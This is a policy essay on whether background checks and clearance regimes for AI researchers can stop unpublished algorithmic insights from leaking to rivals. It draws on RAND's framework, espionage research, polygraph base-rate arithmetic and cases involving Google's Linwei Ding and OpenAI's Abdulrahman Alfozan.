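# Can vetting AI researchers stop algorithmic secrets from leaking?

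## What is being protected, and the argument against relying on vetting

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Besides computing power and data, they need methods for designing, training and running models that get more out of the same chips. AI researchers used to publish most of these methods but increasingly do not, which Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, attribute to commercial interests. Companies and governments now worry that rivals, above all Chinese ones, will obtain the unpublished methods. One proposed remedy is to check researchers' backgrounds before giving them access to secrets, as defence and intelligence employers do. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that checks scaled to the risk would let American AI companies keep recruiting the world's best researchers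 while safeguarding national security. Whether such checks would also stop the methods from leaking depends on how leaks happen.

### Algorithmic insights

In July 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a framework for protecting these methods. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more capable, cheaper or easier to deploy. The definition excludes chips, raw datasets, public machine-learning knowledge, and model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. An algorithmic secret is an insight that its holder keeps unpublished.

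RAND sorts insights by the stage at which developers use them. Training-time insights include model designs such as the transformer (the architecture behind modern language models), better ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how performance grows with computing power. These insights have brought large and lasting gains, and whole research teams often need to know them. Post-training insights improve a model after its main training. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the ones they preferred. Inference insights make a finished model run faster or answer better, for example by storing its numbers at lower precision or by prompting it to reason step by step. Post-training and inference insights cost little to apply, so a small team could use them with a freely available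 model. Training-time insights are much less useful to anyone without a large stock of chips.

RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain each year. If that rate applied to a single company's lead, a developer one year ahead on methods could match a rival's results with a third of the computing power. But researchers published freely for most of those years, so the figure measures what the whole field learned and is weak evidence of how much any one company has kept to itself since.

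### What makes an insight easy to lose

Four properties affect how an insight leaks. The first is size, since a person can memorise a short idea. The second is access, or how many employees need the insight to do their jobs. The third is medium, since an insight may be kept in code, in documents, on a slide, or only in somebody's head. The fourth is observability, or whether outsiders can infer the insight from the product. Any customer can see that a model reasons at length before answering, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two properties that affect what an insight is worth to a rival. One is transferability, or how well it carries over to other models and hardware. The other is shelf life, which ends when a better technique replaces the insight or somebody else discovers it. This can take anywhere from a few weeks to years.

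The size of a secret affects how it can leak. Some insights fit into a few lines of pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. He was asking for government help at the time, and the dollar figure is a round one, but a secret that short can be passed on in a sentence. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much for anyone to memorize. A rival has to obtain the files or hire people who can build something similar again.

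Model weights are different from both. They are a single digital object, far too large to pass on in conversation, and a company can keep them on guarded servers and off every laptop. Someone who steals them can run the model immediately, without doing any research. Using a stolen insight means building it into a new model, which takes chips, data and engineers, but the same insight can be used in successive generations of models.

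Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it contains. Participants in their workshop thought that something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could have leaked through an overheard phone call. This evidence is expert impression rather than measurement. A few overheard lines tell a competent rival what to try, but they do not supply tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people have not written down, and they probably leave out what failed. Most important insights also exist in several forms at once. A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal document and in the heads of the people who devised it, so locking the repository still leaves the document and the people exposed.

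### Vetting and the clearance regime

Vetting means checking a person's background, contacts and conduct to decide whether to trust them with sensitive access, both when they join and afterwards. A clearance regime combines vetting with duties and controls for people who have already passed: security briefings, an obligation to report certain contacts, need-to-know rules under which each person sees only what their work requires, and review of papers before publication. RAND's lists of security measures also separate staff screening from nondisclosure agreements, training, relationship reporting, publication review and exit procedures. People often say "clearance" when they mean only the background check, which causes confusion because the other measures can address risks that vetting misses. For example, a loyal but talkative researcher will normally pass vetting, but a security briefing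 might make her more careful.

### How a secret gets out

We can classify the ways a developer loses a secret by whether an insider knowingly betrays it and whether someone outside the company deliberately tries to collect it.

| | An outsider sets out to collect it | No outsider sets out to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| **An insider knowingly betrays it** | Theft by a recruited or planted employee; a job move in which the new employer asks for files | An employee copies files unprompted, for a start-up or a future job |
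| **No insider knowingly betrays it** | Elicitation; intrusion by hackers or eavesdroppers; close study of a released product | Ordinary talk; job moves in which people take only what they know; papers; independent rediscovery |

The top row covers the cases in which vetters have something to look for. The methods RAND describes include bribery, extortion and placing a candidate whom a foreign service has trained for the job.

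None of the routes in the bottom row requires a disloyal insider. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack discussion channels open to the whole company. A company can also give an insight away by publishing it in a paper, and customers can study the products it sells. With independent rediscovery, a second group finds the same thing through its own work, and the secret loses its value even though nothing has leaked.

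Two of the routes don't fit neatly into the grid. One is elicitation, which means drawing a secret out of someone in conversation without their realising that anybody is collecting it. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* recounts a story OpenAI uses to train its staff, in which a spy with a child keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground, makes small talk with an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work. The spy is committing theft, but the employee thinks it is an ordinary chat, and nothing in the employee's background would distinguish them from a colleague who had the same chat with a parent who wasn't a spy.

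Job moves also make it hard to separate disloyalty from ordinary conduct. An engineer betrays his employer if he copies confidential files before leaving for a competitor, but not if he takes only the skill he has built up over ten years. In both cases his motive may be to advance his career, and he may have been loyal when his employer screened him. Mint mentions litigation between OpenAI and Apple over allegations that poached employees took files with them, and a similar allegation by Elon Musk's company xAI against an engineer who went to OpenAI. The same report quotes Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insider risks, saying that verifying someone and then trusting them can miss a threat that develops over time. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the departing engineer is a fair example of what he means. An engineer might also copy nothing but remember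 what the files contain and, as RAND observes of former employees, he may not recognise that what he remembers is proprietary.

### The argument in four premises

The argument against relying on vetting has four premises, and the last depends on the other three.

Premise 1: Vetting addresses only disloyalty. It keeps out or removes people who would betray a secret or could be induced to.

Premise 2: Most of the algorithmic know-how that reaches rivals gets there without disloyalty.

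Premise 3 is that a rival who fails to steal an insight will soon get it, or something as good, through diffusion.

Premise 4: Vetting therefore removes only a small share of the loss.

The first premise is almost true by definition, but a check on conduct might reveal recklessness as well as treachery, and people who know they will be checked again may behave more carefully. The premise is also false if "vetting" means the whole clearance regime, which includes publication review and briefings aimed at loyal people.

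Premise 2 is hard to establish because it is a claim about proportions, and a company seldom learns that an employee's dinner conversation ended up at a competitor. The security experts RAND consulted did worry a great deal about inadvertent talk. But even if most secrets leak innocently, say nine in ten, the tenth might be worth more than the rest together, because innocent leaks are indiscriminate and a spy can ask for the specific thing his employer lacks.

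This is why the argument depends so heavily on Premise 3. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thief would bring a rival a secret two months after its discovery, and that the rival would otherwise get it after fourteen. Vetting that stops the thief adds twelve months to the developer's head start, the time between finding an insight and a given rival having it. If ordinary diffusion would take only three months, stopping the thief adds only one. Even stopping every spy might therefore be worth very little or a great deal, depending on how soon rivals would get the secrets anyway. Rivals seem likely to get small, observable insights quickly by other means. They seem less likely to do so with a large pipeline that depends on tacit knowledge and leaves no trace in the product, so the argument is weakest there.

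### The case for lockdown

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the other side. The Indian Express reports that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after that year's intrusion. In 2024 he made his argument public, saying that algorithmic secrets needed protection even more urgently than model weights because companies were already developing the methods that far more powerful systems would depend on. He expected that keeping these secrets would give American developers a lead equivalent to having ten to a hundred times as much computing power. He estimated that US export controls on chips raised Chinese costs by perhaps a factor of three, and argued that American companies were losing a similar advantage through poor security.

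Thousands of people had access to the important secrets, with basically no background checks. He thought the problem could be solved because probably only dozens at a given company needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough. The company could vet those dozens, separate them from everyone else and monitor them intensively. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could wipe out a firm's advantage. He did not explain how they do it, so the example shows that secrets this easy to pass on can be protected, but not that screening is what protects them. To the objection that security slows research, he replied that it is better to work at 90% speed and keep a lead than to lose the lead entirely. This seems right if the choice is between full protection and total loss. But if half the know-how spreads anyway, the country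 accepts the slowdown and keeps a good deal less of its lead than he assumed.

Aschenbrenner's own description of the problem fits poorly with vetting as a solution. He wrote that getting the secrets took no dramatic espionage operation: "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows." Background checks don't stop a loyal researcher from talking too much at a party, or an outsider from looking through a window. His full programme did address such leaks, with secure rooms for all research staff, rigid separation of information, constant monitoring, the threat of prison for leaking and much less freedom to leave. This is a severe clearance regime, and someone could accept all four premises and still agree with him.

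Aschenbrenner's historical example is a bigger problem for Premise 3. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and reluctantly agreed not to publish after his colleague Leo Szilard appealed to him. German physicists had a faulty measurement of their own and nothing to check it against, so they turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this wrong path ultimately doomed their bomb project. If he is right about the causes, withholding a single result delayed a capable rival for years, and independent rediscovery did not prevent the delay. However, the result was protected because Fermi didn't publish it, and screening physicists for loyalty plays no part in Aschenbrenner's account.

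Some of his account is out of date. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks hiring, regards such recruitment as new at frontier AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. These figures do not measure how many leaks the staff have stopped. It is less clear how much internal separation has changed. The Indian Express reports that, according to five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict access controls.

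## How vetting screens people, and what it misses

Vetting deals with only some disloyal people, fewer than the first premise of the argument against relying on it implies. Investigators study a person's past, but many people who betray an employer had no plan to do so when they joined, and someone who already works for a foreign intelligence service may have a spotless record. The best evidence on this comes from the American security clearance system, because government researchers have spent decades studying the people who got through it. Khawam and Schnabel also want AI companies to adapt parts of that system for their most sensitive jobs.

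### From the questionnaire to continuous vetting

An applicant for a clearance first fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and trouble with the police. The answers give investigators somewhere to start, and lying on the form is a crime, which probably discourages some people. But investigators will not learn about a secret relationship if nobody mentions it. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), a study of 209 people who committed espionage-related offences from 1947 onwards, describes Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii. Bishop held a Top Secret clearance and had to report his contacts with foreign nationals. He was having an affair with a Chinese graduate student and passing her classified information, and he changed her name to a man's on his disclosure forms.

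Investigators then compare the answers with police, court, credit, school and employment records, and interview the applicant and people who know them. This works well for finding a hidden conviction or an invented degree, but poorly for finding anything that left no record. It also works less well for years spent abroad, because a foreign government may refuse to open its files, especially if the applicant is its agent. This limit would affect AI companies more than most defence employers. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them came as children, but many must have spent part of their adult lives where American investigators can check very little.

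An official called an adjudicator then decides whether to trust the applicant. American adjudicators follow the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD-4. The one on foreign influence covers ties that another country could use to pressure or tempt the applicant, such as a parent living there. Foreign preference covers applicants acting as if they put another country's interests first. The financial guideline covers debts and unexplained wealth, and personal conduct covers dishonesty and rule-breaking. The rest cover such things as alcohol, drugs, crime and the handling of protected information. Adjudicators are supposed to weigh all of this together, so an old debt that the applicant has since paid off need not count for much.

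*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) looked at 83 people convicted in American courts of crimes that involved taking material from the Department of Defense. It compared what each person did before arrest with an earlier version of the guidelines, which had the same thirteen headings. All 83 had done something that fell under the guideline on protected information, and 82 had done something that fell under personal conduct. It is close to circular to count this as evidence that the guidelines pick out spies, since anyone who takes secret documents home has broken the rules on handling them. As Jaros and colleagues point out, by the time someone has done that, it is probably too late to intervene.

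Money was the most common motive, present in 40 cases, yet only 21 people had shown the kind of behaviour that the financial guideline covers. Jaros and colleagues conclude that the motive was greed rather than debt. A credit check can reveal debt, but it can't detect greed. Blackmail, which is one reason adjudicators ask about embarrassing private conduct, was a motive in only five cases. It has long been included, as "compromise", in MICE (money, ideology, compromise and ego), the standard list of reasons for spying. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, observes that early American thinking about why people spy was based more on conventional wisdom than on research.

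Foreign ties are harder to judge. Of the 83 people, 44 had a foreign relative, friend or associate who might have exposed them to pressure. Without a comparison group of loyal employees, we can't tell whether such ties were more common among the thieves. At an AI company, the share of innocent researchers with such ties would probably be higher than 44 in 83, so an adjudicator who treated every foreign tie as a warning would flag most of the research staff.

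The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years. It has been moving to continuous vetting, in which automated searches of criminal, financial and other records alert officials when something changes. This addresses the most obvious weakness of a check at entry, which is that an employee who was solvent and law-abiding when hired may later run up debts or take an unreported trip. Yet much of what changes in a person's life never reaches a database. Twenty of the 83 people had suffered a setback at work, such as a demotion, that contributed to their decision to take material. Colleagues also saw things that a search of credit records would have missed. In 32 cases somebody noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it.

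Taking material out may leave no trace either. Jaros and colleagues could establish how 45 of the people did it, and ten of those had memorised the material instead of carrying anything out. An algorithmic secret a few lines long would be easy to take this way.

Checks on existing staff sometimes catch spies. Harold James Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Russians in June 1994, and according to Herbig he gave them the names and assignments of every CIA trainee he had worked with. He failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, which prompted an investigation of his travel and finances, and the authorities arrested him in November 1996. But he had been spying for sixteen months before he failed the test, which is longer than many algorithmic insights stay valuable.

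### The base-rate problem

Spies are rare, so even a fairly accurate check will flag many more loyal people than disloyal ones. The best-known worked example comes from *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review that the US Department of Energy commissioned because it was worried about security at its national laboratories. Examiners use the polygraph, or lie detector, to try to infer deception from changes in breathing, heart rate and similar signs. In the example, ten of 10,000 imaginary government employees are spies. The review panel assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though it considered this more generous than the research justified.

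An examiner has to decide how suspicious a result must look before someone fails. If the threshold is low enough to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. Raising it until only 39 loyal employees fail lets eight of the ten spies pass.

Now suppose that an AI laboratory has 2,000 employees and that a foreign service has recruited one of them. Nobody has measured how accurately a background check would pick out this person, so the calculation here simply assumes the accuracy in the panel's example. On the sensitive setting, the check flags 80% of insiders and 16% of loyal employees. On the strict setting, it flags 20% of insiders and 0.39% of loyal employees. The chance that a flagged employee really is an insider is

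*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)),

where *d* is the share of insiders that the check flags, *f* is the share of loyal employees that it flags, and *b* is the share of insiders in the workforce, here 1 in 2,000.

| Workforce | Setting | Insiders flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people, 10 spies (National Research Council) | Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | About 1 in 200 |
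| 10,000 people, 10 spies (National Research Council) | Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |
| 2,000 people, 1 insider (assumed accuracy) | Sensitive | 80% chance of flagging the one | About 320 | About 1 in 400 |
| 2,000 people, 1 insider (assumed accuracy) | Strict | 20% chance of flagging the one | About 8 | About 1 in 40 |

To have a good chance of finding the insider, the laboratory must therefore put about 320 innocent colleagues under suspicion. If it suspects only about eight, it will probably miss him. A check that catches four insiders in five would have to wrongly flag fewer than one of the 1,999 loyal employees, on average, for a flagged employee to be as likely guilty as innocent.

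Vetting involves much more than a polygraph test, and federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs. But the rest of vetting may be no more accurate. The panel counted background investigations and questionnaires among the alternatives to the polygraph, and concluded that nobody had yet shown any alternative to perform better. The evidence on the polygraph was also limited. All 57 studies the panel used to estimate its accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where the examiner knows what to ask about. Someone screening employees has to ask general questions about unknown offences, and the panel thought the polygraph was almost certainly less accurate in that setting.

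A better objection is that a flag need not lead to dismissal. Doctors often follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council panel noted that the polygraph had no such follow-up test, and advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further. A laboratory could investigate 320 people, but nearly all the investigations would find nothing, and an investigation of a careful insider might find nothing either.

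A second check would help if it made different mistakes from the first. Suppose it were equally accurate on the sensitive setting, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first. If only people who failed both checks were suspects, the number of loyal suspects would drop from 320 to about 51, and the chance of catching the insider would drop from 80% to 64%. But the errors are unlikely to be completely unrelated. For example, both checks might well flag an employee with family in China. The panel saw good theoretical reasons to combine methods but found no serious studies of such combinations.

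The other way to reduce false alarms is to check fewer people. After the panel reported, the Energy Department cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. If a laboratory checked only the 50 people who knew the details of a particular breakthrough, it would wrongly flag about eight of them on the sensitive setting. One argument for checking only those 50 is that a foreign service would presumably try to recruit from among them. But training-time insights are often useful only if a whole research team knows them, and then the laboratory may have to check several hundred people.

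### When spies turn

The calculation assumes that the insider is already a threat on the day of the check, but at the hiring stage he often isn't. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), which announced the panel's findings, explained that examiners testing job applicants must infer future behaviour from past deeds, which may be very different from the offences they hope to prevent. Only evidence can show whether someone who once lied about taking drugs is more likely to become a spy, and the panel found only one field study, a flawed one, that directly addressed the accuracy of polygraph testing for applicants.

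Jaros and colleagues give the most useful figures on when insiders form their plans. Nine of their 83 people had sought a particular job in order to take material. The researchers found no evidence of such a plan for the other 74. They relied on press reports and other public sources, so they may have missed a few, but the difference is large. If about one insider in nine arrives with bad intentions, and a check at entry catches 80% of those, then detecting existing plans stops only about 9% of all insiders. Most of the others are still loyal when they apply. A strict check might turn some of them away, but only by luck, unless something in their past predicts a later betrayal.

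Most of the 209 people in Herbig's study had been vetted. When they began spying, 138 held a security clearance and 62 did not, with nine cases unknown. The share without a clearance rose from 18% among those who began before 1980 to 43% among those who began in 1990 or later. One reason is that prosecutors have brought more cases over export violations and other offences that need not involve classified information. But 21 of the 62 people without a clearance had an accomplice with access to secrets, often somebody close to them, and screening an employee does not screen that employee's husband or wife.

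Herbig also recorded how people became involved. Of the 207 people for whom this is known, 120 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited 30. So only a little over a quarter fit the familiar picture of an employee recruited by a foreign officer. This is a problem for a system that relies heavily on checking for foreign contacts, because a volunteer may have no suspicious contact until he walks into an embassy.

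Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than twenty years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. Screening at hiring could not have detected a plan he did not yet have. Later checks could have caught him, but he passed two polygraph tests while he was spying, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

Agents who take a job in order to spy may be uncommon, but an intelligence service can train them to get through vetting, and two recruited by Cuba spied for many years. Ana Montes was already a Cuban agent when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency. A fellow student, Marta Velazquez, had recruited her, and in March 1985 the two travelled on false passports to Cuba, where instructors taught them to communicate by coded radio and gave them practice polygraph tests. Montes became her agency's top intelligence official on Cuba and reported to the Cubans for 17 years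 before her arrest in 2001. Cuban intelligence also recruited Kendall Myers and then told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He obtained clearances at the State Department, and he and his wife spied for about thirty years.

### The spies nobody caught

These studies include only people who were found out. Herbig says there are undoubtedly other cases that have not been uncovered or made public. The first study in the series, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), covered 117 people. By 2015 the total had reached 209, partly because old cases kept emerging. Velazquez, for example, became a Cuban agent in 1983, but the public didn't learn of it until 2013.

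Known spies are probably more careless than unknown ones. In the study by Jaros and colleagues, 28 of the 83 people had dealt with an undercover investigator or informant. Such stings are good at catching an amateur who phones an embassy offering to sell something, but less likely to catch an agent whom a competent service has trained and placed in a job. The true share of spies who start a job already planning to spy may therefore be higher than nine in 83.

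Figures on how long people spy have a related problem. Herbig found that 37% of spies who started before 1980 spied for five years or more, compared with 18% of those who started in 1990 or later, and she calls the trend heartening. She may be right, but a study ending in 2015 could include someone who started in 2012 only if the authorities found him quickly, so the recent figures leave out spies who had not yet been caught.

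Critics of vetting also tend to overlook an opposite bias in studies of spies, which leave out the people whom vetters turned away. If few known spies had planned to spy when they applied, that may be because few people with such plans apply, or because the background check stops most of them. Studying only the spies who held clearances can therefore make vetting look less effective than it is.

Deterrence leaves even less evidence, because the people deterred don't appear in any record. Someone who expects to fail a background check may never apply, and an employee tempted to sell a secret may hold back because he thinks the next check would expose him. The National Research Council panel thought polygraph screening probably did deter some people, even though it was bad at detecting spies. It attributed this to people's belief in the test rather than the test's accuracy, and warned that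 officials who share this belief may neglect other protections.

We therefore cannot learn from these studies how many betrayals vetting prevents. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare similar workforces with and without vetting, and find a way to count undiscovered betrayals. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to AI companies. Jaros and colleagues caution against generalising to the private sector, and more than half of the people they studied were in the armed forces when they began taking material. A highly paid researcher whom several rivals would like to hire has different temptations from a soldier, and can profit legally from what he knows.

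### Vetting AI staff in 2026

A private company cannot search intelligence files, so its vetting is weakest against a candidate whom a foreign intelligence service has prepared. The federal government has proposed to help. In June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the heads of the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The help may include sharing intelligence about threats, testing companies' security and "assisting with personnel vetting". The agencies' 120-day deadline passed on 3 October.

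The memorandum contains only those four words on vetting AI staff. It sets no standard for the checks, does not specify which employees they would cover, and does not require companies to accept them. The likely benefit is access to information that employers lack. An intelligence agency might know, for example, that a candidate's former supervisor works for a foreign intelligence service, which the candidate's own records would not reveal.

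State law complicates vetting for companies that want to do it themselves. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, as Khawam and Schnabel describe it, an employer that buys a background report from an outside investigator must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy. The Act does not prohibit background checks, but Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that it can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because nobody would want to show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. A subject who really was an agent would learn from the report what investigators know.

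Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would deal with Lyons's objection, but would take away the candidate's right to see the report. Because of the base-rate problem, most people who fail a sensitive check are innocent, and seeing the report is how an innocent candidate would discover that an investigator had confused him with somebody else. If the company receives a recommendation without reasons, it cannot correct the mistake either. An independent appeal seems necessary, perhaps before a reviewer allowed to see the file.

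The scaled checks that Khawam and Schnabel propose would come in tiers. For most employees, the company would check only immigration or citizenship status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test for dangerous capabilities would also face questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts with certain countries. The few who could copy model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous scrutiny, along the lines of SEAD-4 and with continuous vetting. This is a sensible way to limit false alarms. But the top tier is designed around weights and safeguards, and the people who know the best algorithmic secrets may not be in it. A researcher who understands a new training method could explain it to a rival even without being able to copy any weights. A company worried about leaks of algorithmic insights would have to assign people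 to tiers by what they know as well as by which systems they can reach.

Companies have meanwhile kept building their own security teams. In November 2026 OpenAI was advertising for a senior global security investigator with counterintelligence skills, according to The Straits Times. Such teams have the least power over executives, who often know the most. Aernout Reijmer, formerly head of security at the chip-equipment maker ASML, guessed that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security staff, said in the same article that security teams cannot veto how executives live.

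## Deliberate theft, and whether vetting would have stopped it

Most of the convicted insiders studied by researchers had no plan to betray their employer when they took the job. But those studies deal largely with soldiers and government staff, and very few thefts from AI companies have come to court. We can learn a little more from individual cases by asking the same four questions about each: whether anyone had recruited the person before he took the job, what a background check would have shown, what he took, and whether it reached a rival who could use it. If it didn't, the theft did not shorten the developer's lead over that rival, however serious the crime.

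### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, worked for several technology companies and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Nothing public suggests that anyone had recruited him by then. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the indictment dates his first upload of confidential files to a personal account to May 2022, and by about June he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, the offer came several months after the copying began. When the case first became public, Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) instead described a job offer followed by thefts that began in 2021. The later accounts are probably right, since they follow a second indictment and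 a trial. The order matters because, if the offer had come first, a check of his outside contacts might have caught him before he took anything.

A background check on Ding in 2019 would have shown an immigrant engineer with nine years of study and work in the United States, a common background in Silicon Valley. A later investigator might well have noticed something in his travel or in Chinese company records. In late 2022 he travelled to China and visited the company, Rongshu, and around December he began taking part in meetings with investors. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said that he told Google about neither company, and that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan he had an intern use his badge so that he would seem to be in the office. By the time of the 2022 trip, though, he had already been copying files for about half a year, and he stopped in May 2023.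 Discovering him in 2023 would have been too late to prevent most of the copying, but perhaps early enough to recover the files before he left Google.

Accounts differ on how much he took. NDTV Profit reports that the second indictment mentioned more than 1,000 files, while Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives a total of about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight excludes chips, so even this theft, the best documented from an AI company, was only partly a theft of algorithmic secrets. The coordinating software comes closest to fitting the definition, since it could make training cheaper.

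It is also unclear whether the files helped anyone. In November 2023 Ding circulated a document saying that Zhisuan had experience with Google's platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". But this was a sales pitch, and his lawyers argued at trial that there was no evidence anyone had used the material commercially. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions show which companies American officials hold responsible, but officials can sanction a company without showing that it built anything.

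In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the months he was copying, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese state-backed talent programme only later. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, which describes a theft for the benefit of China, is therefore out of date. The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. Ding is appealing, according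 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The court record describes an employee who stole to start a business. No foreign intelligence service was proven to be involved, and vetters looking for links to one would have had little to find.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Most public information about Abdulrahman Alfozan comes from prosecutors and has not yet been tested at trial. Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in a conference room that executives used, and federal agents arrested him on 9 October. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the indictment of 27 October contains a single charge, intercepting oral communications, and does not accuse him of espionage or of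 stealing trade secrets. The article's headline, however, states the eavesdropping allegation as fact. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

Whether anyone recruited him, and for what, is disputed. Prosecutors allege that throughout 2025 and 2026 he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join a Saudi AI initiative, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), relaying WIRED's reporting, dates one of the recruiting messages to May 2026, ten months after OpenAI hired him, so some of the 2025 contact may have come before he was an employee. This account describes a job offer rather than a request to spy. In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent,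 according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

A background check would have found an impressive résumé. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) lists degrees from MIT and Berkeley and internships at Meta, Microsoft and SAP. The suspect had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had no criminal record. The check would also have found ties to Saudi Arabia, and his later ties would have been easy to see. The Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, and in September 2026 he hosted a round table that the Saudi communications minister attended, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times.

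An adjudicator following the federal guidelines would certainly have asked about these ties, but it is harder to say what the adjudicator should have concluded. OpenAI was also meeting officials from the same ministry, and a well-known Saudi engineer in San Francisco could easily know a minister for innocent reasons. His lawyer, William Pernik, complained that his client's birthplace had attracted more attention than anything else and said it was not evidence of anything. If OpenAI had required him to report contacts, it could have compared what he disclosed with what he was doing.

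Most of the material Alfozan allegedly sought came from executive meetings. Prosecutors said in a 23 November filing that they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), these included dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September, many of them about "what may be trade secrets". He also allegedly had a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company. At least one of the recorded meetings was with representatives of a foreign government, and prosecutors say he searched internally for information about OpenAI's dealings with Saudi bodies. If they are right, most of this is business and political intelligence. Executives also discussed research in the room, so a recording could reveal which method a company thinks is working,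 but it would be much less likely to contain enough detail for a rival to reproduce the method.

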